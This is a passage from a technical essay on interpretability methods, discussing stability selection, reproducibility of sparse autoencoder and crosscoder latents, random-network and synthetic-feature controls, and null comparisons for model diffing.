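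$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

With 1,000 candidates, 20 selections per run and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is $400/(0.8 \times 1000) = 0.5$ false selections.

The bound is easiest to derive if we split the data into two halves each time, as Shah and Samworth (2011) do in *Variable selection with error control*. Suppose an irrelevant variable has at most a $q/p$, or 2 percent, chance of being selected in any half. The halves contain different observations, so its chance of being selected in both is at most 0.04 percent. A variable selected in 90 percent of all halves is missing from 10 percent of them, so at most 20 percent of the pairs can contain a miss, and the variable must be selected in both halves of at least 80 percent of the pairs. For an irrelevant variable, this share averages at most 0.04 percent, so the chance that it reaches 80 percent is at most $0.0004/0.8$,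 or 0.05 percent. Across 1,000 variables, we therefore expect at most 0.5 false selections.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection by predicting vitamin B2 production from the activity of 4,088 bacterial genes in 115 samples. They shuffled the data for all but six genes, so at least 4,082 were irrelevant. The lasso selected 14 shuffled genes when its penalty was chosen in the usual way, while the first four genes that stability selection chose were all unshuffled.

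The 2 percent figure depends on two assumptions. The first, that the method does no worse than random guessing, is harmless. The second is that all irrelevant variables are exchangeable, meaning roughly that the method treats them alike. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may not satisfy the second assumption, although the bound held well in their experiments.

Shah and Samworth drop both assumptions by instead bounding the number of variables that pass the threshold even though the method *rarely selects* them, whether or not they are irrelevant. For example, if a method selects 50 of 1,000 variables, the average selection probability is 5%, and a threshold of 0.6 removes on average at least three quarters of the selected variables whose probability is below that. The bound is very general, but it does not protect against an irrelevant variable that the method selects every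 time.

In Zhao and Yu's example, the lasso selected an irrelevant third variable first and never dropped it, and rerunning it on random halves of the data would mostly give the same result. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso addresses this by multiplying each variable's penalty by a random factor in each run. In some runs, the lasso then selects the relevant variables instead, so the irrelevant variable's selection frequency falls.

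We can try this on the French contract from earlier, where the lasso prefers one composite latent to separate latents for French and legal text. Suppose each latent's penalty is either normal or doubled, with equal probability. Using the composite adds $\sqrt 2$ times its penalty to the lasso objective, while using the separate latents adds the sum of theirs. The lasso therefore chooses the composite in seven of the eight combinations, all except the one where the composite's penalty doubles and both of the others stay normal. If the heavier penalty is five times the normal one, it chooses the composite in five of eight. With a threshold of 0.9, we would reject the composite in both cases, but we would not select the correct pair either. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem doesn't apply here because it excludes candidates that are exact combinations of one another.

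### Finding the same latent in another run

By the same idea, one could train several dictionaries on different text and from different random starts, and trust the latents that recur. But the formula for $\mathbb{E}[V]$ doesn't apply here, because it requires a fixed list of $p$ candidates and every training run creates its own list.

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run need not correspond to latent 500 in another. The auditor therefore first has to decide which latents in the two dictionaries correspond. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents one to one so that their total similarity is as high as possible. They run it separately on the encoder directions and the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner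 both times and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order but different random starting weights, shared only 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. An auditor who compared separately trained SAEs would therefore see large differences even between identical models.

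Additional training runs are of limited help. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Agreement between SAEs rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents.

The similarity requirement matters because the algorithm gives every latent a partner, however poor. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. One pair with medium similarity matched a latent for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the encoder and decoder agreed on a partner for 67 percent of the latents after 5 million tokens, but only 2 percent met the 0.7 standard. After 50 million tokens, 29 percent met it.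 By then the reconstructions were already close to those of the full SAE, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have settled.

One-to-one matching also penalises an SAE for splitting a latent, which the many-to-one matching of Suvorikova and colleagues avoids.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.80 over the best one-to-one matching. This is compatible with the lower figures, which measure the share of latents whose similarity exceeds a cutoff. If every latent had a partner with a similarity of 0.69, the average would be 0.69, but no latents would count as matched.

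An auditor who wants to make a claim about one latent needs many runs. If a latent from one run reappears in both of two further runs, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its chance of reappearing is above 22 percent, since $0.22^2 \approx 0.05$. To show that the chance is above 90 percent, the latent would have to reappear in 29 out of 29 further runs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For each latent, they computed the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The table compares SAEs with different sparsity rules, all with 16,384 latents.

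| Sparsity rule | L0 | Explained variance | Latents that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Latents that reappear in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |

For TopK, more training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off near 8 percent at 10 billion tokens. All runs used the same text in the same order, so the figures probably overstate how many latents would also survive a change of data.

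### Unstable latents can be real

Discarding every latent that doesn't recur would be convenient, and some evidence supports it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing these unstable latents from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for how rarely those fire. The explanations of unstable latents also referred more often to superficial patterns such as parts of words and punctuation.

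But the unstable latents from one run, taken together, spanned nearly the same region of activation space as those from another, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each SAE described the plane with different directions. In such a case the model does use the region, and a claim about the whole region could be sound even though a claim about any one latent would not be.

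Some individual unstable latents also seem to be correct. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, so they could check latents independently against biologists' annotations. They measured a latent's stability by its average similarity to its partners in two other runs. Keeping only latents that scored at least 0.5 raised the share with a recognisable pattern from 12 to 53 percent, but it also discarded all four latents that responded to zinc-binding sites and one that responded to a short motif found in certain enzymes. The motif latent fired on 9 of the motif's 23 instances in the data, 114 times the rate expected for the same amino acid elsewhere.

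These five latents didn't belong to a reproducible region either, at least by Jedryszek and Crook's measure. The filter mostly kept latents that respond to one amino acid everywhere and dropped those that respond to it only in a specific context. A latent for a rare, dangerous behaviour would probably also be context-specific, so an auditor should use stability to decide which latents to examine first, not which to discard.

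### Stable latents can be artifacts

Song and colleagues argue that a latent that appears in many training runs is more likely to be a stable abstraction learned from the data than an artifact of one run. Comparing runs helps rule out artifacts of random initialization, but not artifacts of the loss function, which is the same in every run.

For example, even the best L1 crosscoder wrongly assigns a chat-only latent to the concept with strengths 1 and 0.35. If an auditor trains 20 such crosscoders and all of them get close to the best solution, all 20 will list the latent as chat-only, and stability selection will accept it at any threshold. Latent Decoupling can recur in the same way. The exchangeability assumption fails here because the crosscoder is consistently more likely to produce false differences for concepts that are weaker in one model.

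An auditor who chose a sparsity rule by reproducibility alone would choose the L1 penalty, because L1 SAEs were by far the most reproducible. But the L1 crosscoders of Minder and colleagues had much higher rates of false differences than their BatchTopK crosscoders. The two studies used different models, and one covered SAEs and the other crosscoders, so this doesn't prove that L1 crosscoders reproduce false differences more consistently.

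The auditor has to vary the sparsity rule as well as the random seed to detect this kind of error. If a latent is chat-only in every L1 run, but its counterpart in the BatchTopK runs has a base decoder a third as long as its chat decoder, the L1 penalty probably made the latent look chat-only. Agreement between the two rules is better evidence than agreement between seeds, although composites and absorption can appear under both rules.

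## Control experiments in which the right answer is known

Researchers need test cases with known answers to find mistakes that persist when they repeat an analysis with new seeds, new text or another sparsity rule. They can analyse an untrained network, generate activations from features they chose themselves, or train a known change into a model and see whether the method finds it.

### Networks that have learned nothing

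In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a randomly weighted version of BERT, an early Google language model. Some directions in its activations correlated significantly, at the usual 5 percent level, with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance.

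A correction for multiple testing removes correlations that arise by chance. It doesn't remove effects that are well above chance but about as large in a random network. Suppose a latent in a trained model classifies positive reviews with 70 percent accuracy, and the best latent in a random network reaches 69 percent. With enough text, both results are highly significant, even though training added only one percentage point.

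The paper therefore recommends testing against random networks instead of chance. The auditor repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the model and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty copies are enough for a p-value of $1/21$, or 0.048. The auditor repeats the search for the best latent in each copy, so the test also corrects for that search. The paper says such controls take little compute, which is true for a classifier but less so for an SAE, because each copy needs its own dictionary. At the 12 GPU-hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed on Gemma 2 2B, 20 dictionaries would take ten days on one GPU.

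Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE and used them to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the latent. In the larger models, the explanations worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. In the smallest models, the explanations for trained networks had a clearer advantage.

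One reply is that a random network still preserves the structure of its input. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has new directions but the same sparse $z$. An SAE can then find latents for individual words because the text contained those words. Heap and colleagues tested this with a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so repeated words no longer shared a vector. The explanation scores fell to about chance, even though the rest of the network kept its trained weights.

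They also found that small random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were, but did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

The latents from random networks were simpler than those from trained networks. One fired on "trainers", whether the text meant shoes or people, and another on "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues measured this range by the entropy of a latent's activation over different tokens. This measure separated trained from random networks much better than the explanation scores did.

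A random network's activations do distinguish the word "trainers", so a latent for it isn't spurious in every sense, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned the concept. The random-network control is therefore most useful for concepts that can't be identified from single words. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work on chess, where SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The control is of little use for checking whether a latent is attributed correctly between a base model and its chat version, because both have been trained.

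### Dictionaries that can barely learn

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. In one baseline they froze the decoder directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

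| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The accuracy column measures how well a single latent classifies texts, for example by language or by a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. Automatic explanations scored 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the trained one.

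In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, the trained SAE was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 comparisons of single-latent accuracy and editing, although they write that the baselines match trained SAEs. The other 19 comparisons showed no significant difference, but with three seeds this is weak evidence of equality.

The soft-frozen SAE is also a poor example of a dictionary that has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of lying within a similarity of 0.8 of a given feature, and conclude that the baseline can't align with features. But it can align with them partly. Let $r$ be a latent's starting direction and $u$ a feature at right angles to it. The constraint allows the decoder to become

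$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even when the researchers tightened the constraint to 0.95, a decoder could still reach a similarity of 0.31.

The other two baselines can use real information too. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when each latent should fire. With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random direction in the activations of a trained model, and the best of 73,728 such directions will separate French from English fairly well.

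So the experiment gives good reason to doubt that a high score proves a dictionary has found the model's features. It doesn't show that trained latents are no better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how SAEs are evaluated, not SAEs themselves. They did not test the baselines on crosscoders.

### Activations built from known features

With artificial activations, a researcher can compare each latent with the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them present at a time. Most designs recovered less than a tenth of the features. The exception was TopK, which recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

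This is a harsh test. By Wainwright's formula for random directions, the lasso would need about 344 entries per activation to pick out the right 20 features, even if it already had the true dictionary, and these activations had only 100. TopK's success shows that the directions could be recovered, but a dictionary that fails here might do better where features overlap less.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic test. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and about 34 are present at a time. The same formula gives a minimum of about 695 dimensions, so the problem is just feasible. The most common features appear in up to 40 percent of activations and the rarest in about 0.05 percent. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, where a specific feature can appear only if its more general parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Siblings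 in a tree never appear together, and there are weaker correlations between features generally.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the feature with the closest direction, then compute precision and recall. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. Raising L0 from 15 to 45 increased recall but lowered precision.

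The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. If precision and recall were both 0.88, about one in eight of a latent's firings would be a false alarm, and the latent would miss about one in eight occurrences of the feature. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The labels gave the classifiers an advantage, but their score shows that the information needed to detect these features was present.

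Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, gave the best reconstructions but learned poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. The SAEs had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

How much of this carries over to real models is uncertain. The activations have about the same length as those in one layer of Pythia-160M, and the overlap between directions is roughly what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns from real SAEs, including the strong latents and weak reconstructions of Matryoshka SAEs. But every feature in the benchmark is a single direction, the correlations are simple, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how often they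 occur. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the benchmark may omit phenomena they haven't thought of.

They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, since a method that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is persuasive only if the artificial data is easier than real data in every respect, and the 100-dimensional example shows that it need not be.

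The benchmark also contains only one model, so it can't be used to measure false differences between models. The artificial model pairs that Jiralerspong and Bricken used can be, but every concept in them was either shared or exclusive to one model. It would be useful to add pairs in which both models have the same features at different known strengths, since an L1 crosscoder gets those cases wrong.

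### Unreliable benchmarks

Known features can also be used to test evaluation measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench and found that two performed poorly.

*Spurious correlation removal* starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents for the irrelevant attribute. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the latents that matter most for one category and checks whether classifiers for other categories still work. Both scores fell over the course of training SAEs on Gemma, at least when the test removed 500 latents, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

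On SynthSAEBench, Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true features and gave it the true activations. It scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When 500 latents were removed, SAEs whose directions better matched the true features tended to score lower (rank correlation $-0.64$). These results depend on the artificial data being realistic, but the decline during training appeared on a real model.

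The measures are also noisy. When Chanin ran targeted probe perturbation five times on the same SAE, removing 50 latents, the average score was 0.094. With a single run of each, two SAEs' scores would have to differ by at least 0.083 to distinguish them reliably. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish four similar Matryoshka SAEs with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

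Accuracy at classifying texts with a few latents was a more reliable measure. With four latents, its rank correlation with the true quality of the directions was 0.76 for single features that the SAE had room for and 0.68 for combinations of such features. But accuracy gets close to its maximum while the learned directions still differ substantially from the true ones. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

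This affects how we should read the frozen baselines. For single-latent accuracy, Chanin puts the smallest reliable difference between two single runs at 0.035, which is more than the 0.029 by which the trained SAE beat the frozen decoder. Averaging over three seeds helps, but a near-tie may still reflect the measure's imprecision more than any similarity between the SAEs. Frozen TopK SAEs also scored close to trained ones on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't transfer. If these scores can't establish whether an SAE has found features, they don't support that conclusion.

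### Planted differences

Researchers can also fine-tune a real model to have a known peculiarity and check whether a diffing method finds it. This keeps the complexity of real activations. Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder found the peculiarity in all ten of their models.

Planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the method finds it measures how often the method misses a change, but not how many false findings it also reports. If a method lists 100 latents and one of them controls the planted behaviour, the method passes the test whether the other 99 are real side effects of training or artifacts.

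Kassem and colleagues' dictionaries had at least 17,000 latents, of which 80 percent were free to differ between the models. They examined the three latents with the most lopsided decoders. In most of the models, the top latent affected the behaviour and the other two had no systematic effect. They count this as a low false-positive rate, but an auditor who investigated all three would have wasted two thirds of the work. The other two could still represent real changes that steering doesn't bring out, which the experiment can't distinguish from artifacts.

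Even a latent with a strong effect can be hard to classify as a real or spurious difference. In models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the Delta-Crosscoder found one latent for harmful behaviour and another for refusal. Adding the refusal latent made the models turn down harmless requests, and subtracting it made them answer harmful ones. The training was not designed to change refusal, and Kassem and colleagues conclude that it did so as a side effect. This is plausible, but steering alone doesn't prove it, because the latent had a similar effect in the base model.

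Researchers who know what they are looking for may also be tempted to accept a loose match. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Adding the relevant latent to the base model produced affection for cats, dogs and elephants, so the latent was broader than the planted preference. To reduce this bias, Kassem and colleagues show a language model the latent's top examples and some steered replies, without naming the topic, and ask it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning.

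A matched control would make planted differences more informative. If one model is trained on false claims about baking, the researchers could train another on the same number of documents with correct claims, then compare each model with the base model. Latents that appear in both comparisons are not specific to the false claims. The control still wouldn't show which of these latents are artifacts, because both models may really have learned more about baking.

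### A null comparison for crosscoders

An auditor could estimate how many spurious exclusive latents a crosscoder produces by comparing two models that should not differ in the respect under study. The identical copies that Kassem and colleagues compared are too easy a test. Even an L1 crosscoder should pass it, because both copies have the same activations and the same penalty, which normally gives every latent two equal decoders.

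A better null would compare two fine-tunes of the same base model, trained on the same data with different random seeds. There seems to be no published crosscoder comparison of this kind, so what follows is a proposal.

The auditor trains one crosscoder on the base model and the fine-tuned model, and another on the two fine-tunes, with the same text, dictionary size and sparsity settings. Let $N_{\mathrm{real}}(t)$ be the number of latents in the real comparison with a relative norm difference of at least $t$. For the null comparison, let $N_{\mathrm{null}}(t)$ be the average number at the two ends of the scale, since neither fine-tune has a special role. A rough estimate of the false discovery rate is then

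$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDR}}(t) = \frac{N_{\mathrm{null}}(t)}{N_{\mathrm{real}}(t)}$$

Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents at their 0.9 cutoff. If a null comparison produced 400, the estimated share of artifacts would be about 13 percent. This resembles the knockoff method, which uses fake variables to estimate how many selections are false, but it lacks that method's guarantee because artifacts may not be equally common in the two comparisons.

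They probably aren't. In the earlier example with a penalty threshold of 0.3, a concept with strength 1 in one model counted as exclusive if its strength in the other was at most 0.44. Two seeds might give strengths of 1 and 0.95, which causes no error, but a base and chat model might have 0.35 and 1, which causes one. The null would therefore miss most cases of Complete Shrinkage. It would mainly catch weak concepts near the threshold, such as one with strengths 0.31 and 0.29, and shared concepts that the crosscoder splits because the two fine-tunes use them on slightly different texts. For an L1 crosscoder, the estimate could be far too low.

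A control that compares two seeds can also count real differences as false. Models trained with different seeds can actually differ, for instance if only one of them learns a behavior from a few training examples. Counting such differences as false is right if the auditor wants to know which behaviors the training data reliably produces, but not if the goal is to find how these two particular models differ.

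To catch Complete Shrinkage, the auditor could instead weaken some concepts in a copy of the model's activations. Using an existing SAE, they would pick a random set $S$ of latents and compute

$$h' = h - 0.65 \sum_{j \in S} f_j(h)\, d_j$$

The copy then still has every chosen direction, at roughly 35 percent of its original strength, so the crosscoder is wrong if it presents any latent as exclusive to the original. Repeating this with other percentages would show how weak a shared concept must be before the crosscoder misattributes it. The chosen latents should overlap little, because weakening several overlapping ones could remove a direction almost entirely. The altered activations don't come from a real model, so the result would apply more to the sparsity rule than to fine-tuning.

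| Null comparison | What it can reveal | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|
| A model and its identical copy | Programming errors and little else | The best decoders are equal under any sparsity rule |
| Two fine-tunes with different seeds | Split concepts and weak concepts near the threshold | Seeds can cause real differences, and few concepts differ much in strength |
| A model and a version trained further on ordinary text | Errors caused by larger changes in strength | The extra text may teach new concepts |
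| A model and a copy with weakened concepts | Complete Shrinkage | The altered activations are artificial |

In each case, the distance between the two sets of activations in the null should match the distance in the real comparison as closely as possible. Otherwise the crosscoder will divide its dictionary differently, and the counts won't be comparable. Counting doesn't work for designs that reserve latents for each model, because the researcher sets the number in advance. For those designs, the auditor would have to compare how many reserved latents pass a separate check, such as Latent Scaling, in the null and in the real comparison.

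A single null comparison also gives only one count, which could be unusually high or low. Seven fine-tunes would allow 21 comparisons, but these would not be independent, since each model appears in six of them. Even if the real comparison produced more exclusive latents than all 21, this would show only that it contains more differences than a change of seed produces, not which latents are real.
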